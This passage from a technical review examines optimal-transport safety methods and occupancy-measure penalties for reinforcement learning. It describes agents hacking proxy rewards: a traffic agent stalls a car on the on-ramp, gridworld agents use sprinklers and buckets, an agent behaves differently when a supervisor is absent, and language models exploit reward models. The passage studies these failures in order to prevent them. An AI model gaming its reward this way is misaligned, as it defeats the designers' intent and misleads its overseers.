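| Kantorovich potential | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.124 |

The middle row splits the total cost according to where the probability starts. Zhu and colleagues describe this row-wise split as standard in a family of imitation methods that reward an agent for resembling an expert. It accounts sensibly for the total but understates the benefit of changing the policy. When the robot spends less time on the ledge and more on the detour, the plan saves two moves, one from the ledge to the depot and one from the depot to the detour. The difference between the ledge and the detour should therefore be 2, as it is for the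 potential, but the row-wise split gives only 1.

With the potential, the robot prefers the detour once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.124, the same threshold as comparing complete policies under Baheri's objective gives. Replacing $C(s)$ with $\varphi(s)$ would therefore repair the update rule in this example. The algorithm would have to update $\varphi$ gradually as the policy changes, to avoid the jumps between extremes that fixed penalties can cause. The repair would not correct a target or distance that places dangerous states too close to safe ones.

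### A bonus from the transport plan

Baheri's 2023 paper contains no experiments. Shahrooei and Baheri (2024), in *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning*, test a revised method that does distinguish between states. They make clear that safer states should have higher target probabilities, and they replace the constant charge with a term for each transition:

$$C(s,s')=\Gamma^*(s,s')\,\|s-s'\|^2,$$

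where $\Gamma^*(s,s')$ is the amount of probability that the cheapest plan moves from $s$ to $s'$. The algorithm multiplies this term by a coefficient $\beta$ and adds it to the reward when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. The idea is that if the plan shifts probability from one state to another, the agent should make the same move.

Training proceeds as follows.

1. Run an episode with Q-learning, choosing a random action with a probability that shrinks over time.
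2. After each step, update the Q-value with the reward plus $\beta C(s,s')$, then set that $C(s,s')$ to zero so that the agent can collect it only once per episode.
3. At the end of the episode, calculate the long-run state distribution of the updated policy.
4. Solve the transport problem again to obtain new bonuses for the next episode.

With a bonus instead of a penalty, the agent loses no reward for entering a state that it visits too often, and it earns extra reward for leaving. The bonus for leaving a dangerous state can be large if the policy spends a lot of time there, because the transport plan then has a lot of probability to move out of that state.

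For the robot in the table above, the bonus is $0.256\beta$ for moving from the depot to the detour, $0.244\beta$ for returning safely from the ledge to the depot, and $0.030\beta$ for getting up after a fall. Averaged over trips with and without a fall, the short route earns $0.222\beta$ per trip, so the detour's advantage is only $0.034\beta$. Even if the robot could collect these bonuses on every trip, $\beta$ would have to exceed 5.8 for it to prefer the detour, nearly fifty times the 0.124 that suffices with the Kantorovich potential.

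A transport plan can also shift probability between any two states, but an agent on a grid can only step to a neighbouring cell. On an empty grid of 15 by 15 cells, the plan has 50,625 entries, one for each ordered pair of cells, and only 840 of them describe a step to a neighbour. The agent can never collect the bonus for any other move. Squared distance helps a little because it favours many short moves over a few long ones.

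The bonus is also small unless $\beta$ is large. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, each collectible bonus is $\beta$ times an amount of probability. All the amounts in the plan sum to one, and the agent can collect each once, so the bonuses in an episode total at most $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, they would be worth at most as much as avoiding a single step in the experiment below. Shahrooei and Baheri do not report their value of $\beta$, so the strength of the effect they tested is unknown.

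### The gridworld experiment

The experiment uses one 15 by 15 grid with obstacles. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It receives 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting an obstacle and −1 for any other move. Shahrooei and Baheri trained their method and plain Q-learning for 500 episodes each, with five random seeds.

With this method, the agent hit obstacles about 30% less often on average and converged about 150 episodes sooner. Its episodes also shortened faster, and its return was higher.

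The higher return is not evidence of better behaviour, because the plotted return includes the transport bonus, which is never negative. Shahrooei and Baheri give this as the reason their curve is higher. A fair comparison would train with the bonus but plot only the original reward.

Episode length and collisions don't have this problem, but faster learning could explain both results. An agent that finds the goal sooner takes fewer steps and has fewer opportunities to hit anything. Suppose both agents had the same average number of collisions per episode until they converged, and none afterwards. If plain Q-learning converged after 500 episodes and the new method after 350, the new method would have 30% fewer collisions without being any more cautious. Measuring collisions per step, or collisions after both agents had converged, would help to distinguish caution from faster learning.

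The target may explain why the bonus could speed up learning. Each cell starts with a safety score of 1 and loses 0.3 for every adjacent obstacle or border, except the goal, which keeps a score of 1. These scores are not a distribution, since they add up to 207 on a grid without obstacles, ignoring the exception for the goal. A transport plan can match the agent's distribution to the target only if both have the same total, so the scores must be divided by their sum before step 4, a detail that the paper omits.

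After this scaling, each open cell has a target share of 0.48%, each cell along a wall 0.34% and each corner 0.19%. The target is therefore close to uniform, and it assigns 18% of the agent's time to cells next to the border, which the scores mark as less safe. As with the uniform target in the second section, matching it means visiting every part of the grid. A shortest path between opposite corners covers only 29 of the 225 cells, so even a perfectly safe delivery is far from this target. A bonus for moving from heavily visited cells to rarely visited ones would act largely as an incentive to explore, which could help Q-learning find the goal sooner.

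The agent's own distribution is also ambiguous, because the task ends when the agent reaches the goal. If the calculation treats the goal as a state that the agent never leaves, every policy that reliably reaches it has the same long-run distribution, with all its weight on the goal. The plan would then move probability only out of the goal, and the agent would never collect a bonus. The calculation must therefore use another convention, such as a restart after each episode, but Shahrooei and Baheri do not specify one. They also do not report the transport cost to the target, so the experiment doesn't show that their method brought the agent's distribution closer to the target.

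The baseline, plain Q-learning, has no safety mechanism beyond the penalty of 10 for a collision, which limits what the results can show about safety. The experiment does not include a method for constrained Markov decision processes, which could have put a budget on collisions, or a shield, which could have blocked moves into known obstacles. It also omits two simpler controls, Q-learning with a larger collision penalty and Q-learning with 0.3 subtracted from the reward for every adjacent obstacle or border. The second control would use the same safety scores without any transport, so if it did as well as the agent with the transport penalty, the transport calculation would be unnecessary.

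The reward in this experiment already discourages the behaviour that the target is meant to prevent. The risk-averse experiment by Givchi and colleagues does not have this problem, but its target came from an already cautious policy, so it does not show that a designer can write a useful target by hand.

Shahrooei and Baheri acknowledge that the method needs an accurate target, which is hard to specify in a complex environment, and that it has to solve a transport problem after every episode. The size of that problem grows with the square of the number of states, so a grid of 100 by 100 cells would have a transport plan with 100 million entries. They suggest learning the target during training, possibly with feedback from human experts, and using approximate transport methods.

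### From state profiles to unstable action values

The next paper in this line of work, *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2025), uses no target distribution. Its method applies optimal transport to the values of the actions available in one state, and is intended to improve safety "without relying on expert knowledge or predefined safety constraints".

It builds on SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that corrects each Q-value using the action the agent actually takes next. In each state, the algorithm scales the current Q-values of the actions so that they sum to one, and does the same with the target values from the latest update. It then calculates a transport plan between these two distributions. The risk indicator of an action is

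$$U(s,a)=\frac{\bigl|\text{flow out of }a-\text{flow into }a\bigr|}{W},$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The agent chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a)-\beta U(s,a)$, apart from occasional random actions. In the paper's worked example, four actions have Q-values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and indicators of 0.21, 0.37, 0.78 and 0.62. With $\beta=0.5$, the agent chooses the action worth 0.3 over the one worth 0.4, because its value is more stable.

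The numerator, the flow out of an action minus the flow into it, equals the action's share in the first distribution minus its share in the second, whichever transport plan the algorithm finds. The transport calculation therefore affects the indicator only through $W$, which is the same for all actions in a state and so doesn't change how the indicator ranks them.

With two actions, the indicator has no effect. The two shares sum to one, so if one rises by 0.1, the other falls by 0.1, and both actions have the same $U$. The delivery robot has two actions at the depot and no choice elsewhere, so it would behave as it does under ordinary SARSA, whatever the value of $\beta$.

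This contradicts the paper's main theorem, which states that, for a large enough $\beta$, the agent's long-run probability of being in a risky state is at most $c$ times that of ordinary SARSA, for some constant $c$ below 1. For the delivery robot, the two probabilities are equal. The theorem also cannot hold in general because the algorithm never uses the set of risky states, so the same result would have to apply to the set of all other states. The agent would then spend a smaller share of its time in both sets than under ordinary SARSA, which is impossible because the two shares must sum to one. The proof relies on the intuition that actions leading to hazards accumulate a larger indicator, but does not derive this from the definition of $U$.

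An action with a stable value can still be unsafe. If an action always leads off a cliff, its outcome is predictable, and its indicator can be low once the agent has learned its value. Only the Q-value then discourages the agent from choosing it. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as "a detector of value instability across actions", which is more precise than calling it a measure of risk.

The experiments are stronger than the 2024 gridworld ones because they use 50 random seeds and because the indicator affects only the choice of action, so the plotted returns don't include a bonus. The clearest results come from a task in which the agent has to walk past a cliff while avoiding trap cells that force it over the edge.

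| Average number of falls | SARSA | Q-learning | Risk-averse SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7 grid, low uncertainty | 72.7 | 61.5 | 21.7 |
| 10 × 7 grid, high uncertainty | 196.9 | 77.6 | 30.1 |
| 30 × 21 grid, high uncertainty | 523.6 | 362.7 | 196.5 |

In the low-uncertainty version, these numbers amount to 70% fewer falls than SARSA and 65% fewer than Q-learning. The paper's text gives reductions of 35% and 30% for the same case and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

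In a second task, some cells of a 10 by 10 grid give a random reward between −12 and 10. At low uncertainty, the risk-averse agent had an average return of −12.0, compared with −15.7 for SARSA and −13.4 for Q-learning. The standard deviations ranged from 13 to 17, so individual runs varied far more than the averages differed.

The method did much worse when the agent could not see where the obstacles were. A simulated rover had to cross a grid and could locate an obstacle only from an adjacent cell, and then only 60% of the time. The risk-averse version hit obstacles 5% less often than the standard one at low uncertainty and 1% less often at high uncertainty, where it also had a lower return. On a 30 by 30 grid, both versions averaged 30,026.71 collisions. Shahrooei and Baheri attribute the decline to different states producing similar observations, which makes the estimated values unreliable.

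These experiments compare the method only with SARSA and Q-learning. They also provide no evidence about targets over states, because the method does not let a designer specify them, such as a limit on the time at the foot of the stairs.

### The 2026 survey's assessment

Zhu and colleagues review work on optimal transport in reinforcement learning available up to April 2026. They report that the 2024 experiment showed practical safety gains on small discrete tasks, and describe the approach as a way to shift an agent away from risky decisions without a hard constraint. They also warn that a poor target can push learning in the wrong direction, as the half-depot, half-ledge target does with the delivery robot.

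Their general conclusions suggest that transport is most useful in a safety method when two distributions barely overlap and the distance between states matters for the task. If the distance is irrelevant, transport mostly adds computation. The 2024 gridworld doesn't take advantage of these strengths, because it uses straight-line distance between cells, which ignores any obstacle between them, and its nearly uniform target overlaps with every policy.

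In their survey, Zhu and colleagues also question whether the gains in this field come from transport itself. Dong, Omori and Ross found that much simpler measures of proximity performed as well as transport-based rewards on standard imitation benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend experiments that change one component at a time, keeping the state representation and the learning algorithm fixed. For a hand-written safety target, such an experiment would compare the Kantorovich potential with the raw safety scores and a plain collision penalty.

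No other published experiment appears to test a hand-written risk profile. Under safety, the survey's tables list only Baheri's original proposal, the 2024 gridworld and the 2025 method, which has no target over states. The experimental evidence for a hand-written risk profile therefore comes from a single grid and five random seeds. Researchers more often take the target from the behaviour of an expert or an existing policy, which ensures that at least one policy can produce it.

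## Staying close to a trusted policy when the reward is flawed

Laidlaw and colleagues take the target from an existing policy that the designer chooses as a reference, such as a model of how people drive, and penalise the agent when its occupancy measure moves away from that policy's. The reference policy identifies the behaviour for which the designer trusts the reward, whereas Baheri's risk profile describes which states are safe.

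### What counts as reward hacking

Designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they train the agent on a proxy reward. In the traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues use, cars join a highway from an on-ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The true reward is higher when commutes are short, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. An agent trained on the proxy stops one of its cars on the ramp and leaves it there. The cars behind it can't merge, so highway traffic speeds up and the average speed rises, while the commutes of the cars stuck on the ramp grow without limit.

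A definition of this failure has to specify what makes a reward a reasonable proxy, because an agent trained on the negative of the true reward would also do badly, yet that reward is not a reasonable proxy. Under an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, which almost never happens in practice.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy to settle the question. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy reward and $R$ the true one. Subtract from each its average under the reference policy, and divide by its standard deviation there:

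$$\tilde Z=\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\rm ref},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma},\qquad Z=\frac{R-J(\pi_{\rm ref},R)}{\sigma}.$$

The proxy is $r$-correlated if the average of $\tilde Z Z$ over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits equals $r$, with $r>0$. This average is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Average speed is such a proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The two rewards may differ by any amount on state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits.

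Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy that correlates with the true reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. A mediocre policy that earns at least as much true reward as the reference is therefore not reward hacking.

The delivery robot can hack its reward too. Suppose the designer rewards deliveries as before but forgets that each fall costs 5 in repairs, and that the reference policy takes the short route on one trip in ten. The robot rarely falls under this policy, so the proxy has a correlation of 0.70 with the true reward. Training on the proxy leads to $p=1$. The average proxy reward rises from 0.313 to 0.429, but the average true reward drops from 0.289 to 0.190.

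### A lower bound on the true reward

The main theorem covers every policy that stays within the state-action pairs the reference policy visits. For such a policy,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\rm ref},R)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\rm ref},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\rm ref})}\right).$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The designer cannot measure it. The first term in the brackets is the improvement in proxy reward, which the designer can measure. The square root is the largest part of that improvement that could be illusory. It grows as the agent moves away from the reference policy, and it shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

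The proof looks at $\tilde Z-rZ$, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy its average is zero and its variance is $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$. Under the new policy its average is

$$\sum_{s,a}\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\rm ref}(s,a)\bigr)\bigl(\tilde Z(s,a)-rZ(s,a)\bigr).$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which also gave the chi-squared bound on time in unsafe states, limits this sum to at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The sum equals the proxy improvement minus $r$ times the true improvement, so rearranging gives the theorem.

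With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the square root is 0.6, so the proxy has to improve by more than 0.6 standard deviations before any true improvement is guaranteed. If it improves by 0.8, the true reward improves by at least $(0.8-0.6)/0.8=0.25$. The proxy improvement cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is 1 here, so the bound can guarantee a true improvement of at most 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.87 and this maximum drops to 0.27. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a sharper bound. At a correlation of 0.8, its threshold is also 0.6, but a proxy improvement of 0.8 guarantees a true improvement of 0.28 instead of 0.25.

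Multiplying out the constants gives an objective that an agent can optimise without knowing the true reward:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\rm ref})},\qquad \lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The reference policy has zero divergence, so its bound is also zero. The best policy for this objective does at least as well, so it cannot be reward hacking, but it may not improve on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation below 1, there are problems in which some policy raises both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

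The robot's reward depends only on the state, so the theorem also holds for state distributions. Always taking the short route raises the proxy by 0.36 standard deviations, but the square root of the chi-squared divergence is 2.1, so the penalty is 1.5. The robot therefore keeps the reference policy and does not hack the reward. It also does not switch to taking the detour on every trip, which has a higher true reward (0.300) but a lower proxy reward. The penalty coefficient recommended by the theory is $\lambda=0.229$. With a coefficient below 0.054, the robot takes the short route every time.

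### Why a limit on actions is too weak over long horizons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgments, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty compares the two models' action probabilities in each state the agent visits, which is easy to calculate because policies output these probabilities. It doesn't account for how the actions change which states come next.

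Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The agent chooses insulin doses, the true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. An agent trained on the proxy with an action penalty gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy. The two policies look alike at each step, but the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

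*SAT* (2026), a paper on training several language models together, bounds the total variation between two policies' discounted state distributions by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest total variation between their action probabilities in any one state. At $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 99. For example, if the reference policy always stays on a platform and a new policy steps into an inescapable pit with a probability of 1% per step, their action probabilities differ by 0.01, but at this $\gamma$ their state distributions differ by 0.50.

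Laidlaw and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for penalties that are an increasing function of the average f-divergence between action distributions over the discounted steps. For any such penalty and any correlation below 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

The construction needs only four states. In state A the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, and in state B the true reward is −1 and the proxy is 1. The agent can move from A to B but not back. The two rewards agree in the other two states, which the agent can never leave, and this agreement makes the proxy correlate with the true reward. The reference policy leaves A with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and the hacking policy doubles that probability.

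| Correlation 0.8 | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving A, reference and hacking policy | 1%, 2% | 0.1%, 0.2% |
| Gain in proxy reward, equal to the loss in true reward | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Average KL divergence between actions | 0.00013 | 0.000013 |
| Occupancy penalty with the recommended $\lambda$ | 0.063 | 0.063 |

As the horizon grows, the change in actions shrinks to almost nothing, while the damage stays the same. An action penalty with a fixed coefficient eventually falls below the proxy gain. The occupancy penalty stays at 0.063, nearly twice the gain, so the agent keeps the reference policy.

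The theorem rules out a single action penalty that works in every environment, because for any fixed penalty the proof constructs an environment with a horizon long enough that the penalty fails. It leaves open whether a designer who knows the horizon could choose a coefficient large enough for the penalty to work.

### Why chi-squared and not KL

The proxy reward can be badly wrong in states that the reference policy almost never visits, because those states hardly affect the correlation between proxy and true reward measured under that policy. Suppose the reference policy spends one millionth of its time in some region, and the new policy spends 1% of its time there. With a correlation of 0.8, the true reward in that region could be 600 standard deviations lower than the proxy reward. The new policy could therefore lose 6 standard deviations of true reward on average.

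The chi-squared divergence between these policies is 100, and $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ is 6, which exactly equals the possible loss. The KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, is 0.08. A KL limit of 0.1 would therefore allow this policy.

### Training with a discriminator

The chi-squared penalty needs the ratio $\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\rm ref}(s,a)$. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a neural network trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. Their method is called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), and each round has five steps.

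1. Collect the same number of runs from the current policy and the reference policy.
2. Train the discriminator $\hat d(s,a)$ to be high on pairs from the current policy and low on pairs from the reference policy.
3. Estimate the divergence $\widehat{\chi^2}$ as the average of $e^{\hat d(s,a)}-1$ over the current policy's pairs.
4. Replace each reward with $\tilde R(s,a)-\dfrac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\bigl(e^{\hat d(s,a)}-1\bigr)$.
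5. Update the policy on these rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy gradient method.

The discriminator minimises binary cross-entropy. At the minimum, its output $\hat d$ is the logarithm of the ratio, so $e^{\hat d}$ is the ratio. The charge in step 4 is the derivative of the penalty with respect to the time spent in each state-action pair, as in the section on policy optimisation. For a KL penalty, the charge is $\lambda\hat d(s,a)$.

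The penalty grows exponentially with $\hat d$, so when $\hat d$ is large, a small error in it becomes a huge error in the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cap the penalty and ignore the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate the divergence. Training without a cap crashed with numerical errors, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. The cap loses some of the advantage of chi-squared, because the penalty stops growing once it reaches the cap, however rare the state is under the reference policy.

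To check the discriminator, they compared its output with the exact log-ratio in the glucose simulator and found that it was a good approximation.

### Results in four simulated environments

Besides traffic and glucose, the experiments include a simulated COVID-19 epidemic and a small gridworld. In the epidemic, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides of some decisions. In the gridworld, the agent waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it.

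The reference policy for traffic imitates a standard model of human driving, the one for glucose imitates a conventional insulin controller, and the one for the epidemic imitates a mix of hand-written and real government responses. In the gridworld, the reference policy was trained on the true reward but takes a random action 10% of the time.

The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, with the best coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

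| | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
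| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked its reward in every environment. The evidence for occupancy penalties is clearest in the glucose environment, where the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward, while both action penalties ended slightly below the reference. In the epidemic environment, the action penalties barely changed the result. The state-action chi-squared penalty did better but closed only 11% of the gap.

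The results are less favourable in the traffic environment. The chi-squared action penalty closed 73% of the gap, not far behind the 84% for its state-action counterpart. The state-only penalties were weak or unreliable. With chi-squared, the agent scored −2.18, hardly better than the reference policy. With KL, the median was −1.34 but the standard deviation was 22.6, which is consistent with four seeds behaving well and the fifth scoring about as badly as an agent with no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues write that occupancy penalties consistently outperform action penalties, but these two state-only results are exceptions.

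### Choosing the coefficient without seeing the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues selected the coefficient for each row by its true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not do. The choice mattered a great deal in the glucose simulator, where they tried seven coefficients for the state-action chi-squared penalty, spanning a factor of 100. Three produced policies that beat the reference policy, and the other four did worse, with scores from −93 to −164.

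One of those four is hard to reconcile with the theory. At $\lambda=\tilde\sigma$, the largest value tested, the penalty is at least as large as any possible gain in proxy reward, so a perfect optimiser could not do worse than the reference policy. Training started from that policy, yet the median score was −113.3, compared with −72.6 for the reference. The theorem applies to the exact divergence, so its guarantee does not hold when the discriminator or the policy updates are inaccurate.

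The recommended coefficient also depends on the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, which the designer doesn't know. The best coefficients for the state-action chi-squared penalty were between 0.02 and 0.2 times $\tilde\sigma$. The theory recommends values this low only when the correlation is about 0.98 or higher. If the proxies were less correlated than that, the best-scoring agents had a weaker penalty than the guarantee requires.

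For a learned reward, the designer can estimate a lower bound on the correlation. If the mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r\ge 1-\epsilon$. For example, an error of 20% of the variance ensures a correlation of at least 0.8. Measuring that error requires some true rewards, such as careful human ratings.

### Where the reference policy never goes

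If the delivery robot's reference policy always takes the detour, a single trip to the ledge makes the chi-squared divergence infinite. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee about the short route, even if a new railing has made it safe. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the true reward in places the reference policy never visits can be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation. ORPO's cap keeps the penalty for visiting such places finite, so an agent may still go there if the proxy reward is high enough, and the guarantee no longer applies if it does.

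Safety in this framework is also relative to the reference policy. Under its reference policy, the robot takes the short route on one trip in ten and falls at least once in 39% of 100-step shifts. A robot that matches this policy perfectly is not hacking its reward, but it falls just as often. A safer reference policy would reduce falls, but it would also visit fewer states in which the agent could learn something better. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes the same tension between suppressing hacking and permitting legitimate improvement.

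### Language models that answer once

For a language model that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Prompts come from a dataset, so the policy doesn't affect which states occur. The occupancy measure is the prompt's probability times the response's probability, and the prompt's probability cancels in the ratio between two policies. Because of this, Laidlaw and colleagues prove, every f-divergence between the occupancy measures equals the same divergence between the response distributions, averaged over prompts.

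One can also treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action, with the text so far as the state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the ratio between the occupancy measures is the product of the individual tokens' probability ratios, and its logarithm is a sum. The KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each token. This matches the usual implementation, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as penalizing each token by $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models and adding the reward at the end of the response.

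The choice between KL and chi-squared still matters. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty scored 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. Chi-squared was easier to tune, since it beat the reference at five of nine coefficients, while KL did so at two of nine.

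Another language model also compared the responses with the reference model's. With chi-squared, each of the five seeds won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. With KL, the median was 51.5%, but one seed hacked its reward and won only 12%. The median advantage is small, so the main benefit here is reliability across seeds.

Small changes can still do damage when the reward depends on only a few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies models rewarded when their final answer agrees with the majority of their own answers. The KL penalty adds up over all the tokens that change, so a model can collapse onto one final answer with only a small penalty if its reasoning stays close to the reference model's.

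### Agents that act over many turns

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ when language models hold long conversations or use tools, but whether they do depends on how the state is defined.

Suppose the state is the full transcript, including every reply from a user or tool. Given the same transcript, each reply has the same probability under both policies, so the replies cancel in the ratio. The KL divergence between occupancy measures is therefore still the discounted sum over the agent's actions. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the simplest case, where running a program always gives the same output, so the probability of a whole run is the probability of the tokens the model wrote.

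Suppose instead that the state is the condition of the outside world, such as the contents of a database. Many transcripts now lead to the same state, and merging them cannot raise the KL divergence, so the summed token penalty is at least as strict as a KL penalty on states with the same coefficient. But much of the token penalty may fall on differences that don't matter. It penalizes the agent for rephrasing a harmless query, whereas a penalty on database states applies only when the contents change. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns an average over steps that is a hundred times smaller than the sum at $\gamma=0.99$.

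Recent work on language agents still mostly limits divergence in actions. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) gives the standard objective for tool-using agents as the reward minus a KL penalty between output distributions. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bounds a change in occupancy, but only within one turn and for two policies that start from the same history, so the bound doesn't cover how often each policy reaches that history. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that this effect deserves attention because training changes which contexts a model later faces.

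An earlier paper, *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), replaced the action constraint with a constraint on state-action occupancy to stop errors from accumulating. In its example, an agent has strayed into a state that the expert's examples don't cover. The action constraint gives no guidance there, so the agent chooses at random. An occupancy constraint favours actions that lead back to the expert's path.

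A discriminator for language models could work much as it does in ORPO. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a discriminator that compares each token and the text before it with an expert's, although the paper's own method compares features of whole responses. A penalty based on such features would detect only changes in behaviour that affect them.

Some protection of this kind is still needed in longer interactions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on conversations with simulated users. The reward model could see earlier replies and so might have penalised repetition, but the trained model still exploited the reward, partly with the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once. No study so far appears to have directly compared occupancy and action penalties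 on a tool-using language agent with a flawed reward.

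## Later tests of closeness to a trusted policy

A penalty on distance from a reference policy has to prevent reward hacking while still letting the agent improve on the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues found penalty coefficients that did both, but mostly in simulators where the reference policy was already fairly good. Later work examines whether such a coefficient always exists, what happens with a weaker reference, and whether a different penalty protects better against reward hacking.

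### Whether any coefficient can work

Opryshko and colleagues compared a reference policy, a hacking policy and an intended policy in each of four small gridworlds. The reference policy learned in a safe version of the gridworld, where hacking was impossible. The hacking policy learned from the observed reward in the full version, and the intended policy learned from the true reward.

Let $J$ be a policy's observed return and $D$ its divergence from the reference. A useful coefficient $\lambda$ has to rank the intended policy above both of the others. The reference has no divergence from itself, so the two requirements are

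$$J_{\rm int}-\lambda D_{\rm int}>J_{\rm ref},\qquad J_{\rm int}-\lambda D_{\rm int}>J_{\rm hack}-\lambda D_{\rm hack}.$$

The first sets an upper limit, $\lambda<(J_{\rm int}-J_{\rm ref})/D_{\rm int}$. If the hack earns more observed reward than the intended policy and lies further from the reference, the second sets a lower limit, $\lambda>(J_{\rm hack}-J_{\rm int})/(D_{\rm hack}-D_{\rm int})$. If the hack earns more and lies no further away, no positive coefficient works. Combining the two limits shows that there is room between them only when

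$$\frac{J_{\rm int}-J_{\rm ref}}{D_{\rm int}}>\frac{J_{\rm hack}-J_{\rm ref}}{D_{\rm hack}}.$$

The intended policy therefore has to gain more observed reward per unit of divergence than the hack does.

Suppose the delivery robot's building gets a goods lift, which always returns the robot to the depot with a reward of 0.8. As before, each fall costs 5 in repairs that the proxy reward leaves out. The best policy always takes the lift, and the hacking policy always takes the short route. If the reference policy takes the lift on 1% of trips, the short route on 1%, and the detour on the rest, the square root of the chi-squared divergence from it is 7.0 for both policies. The hacking policy raises the proxy reward by 0.126 per step and the lift policy raises it by 0.098, so no coefficient ranks the lift policy first. If the reference policy takes the lift on 10% of trips instead, the lift policy's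 distance drops to 2.1, and any coefficient between 0.006 and 0.042 ranks it first.

Each of the four gridworlds contains a different hack. In Box Moving, the agent should move a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a bonus of 5. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell, and the agent is penalized for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10, while a diamond is worth 1.

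The table shows the percentage of ten random seeds for which some positive coefficient satisfies both requirements. Softmax policies choose each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. Epsilon-greedy policies choose a random action 5% of the time and the best action otherwise.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
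|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

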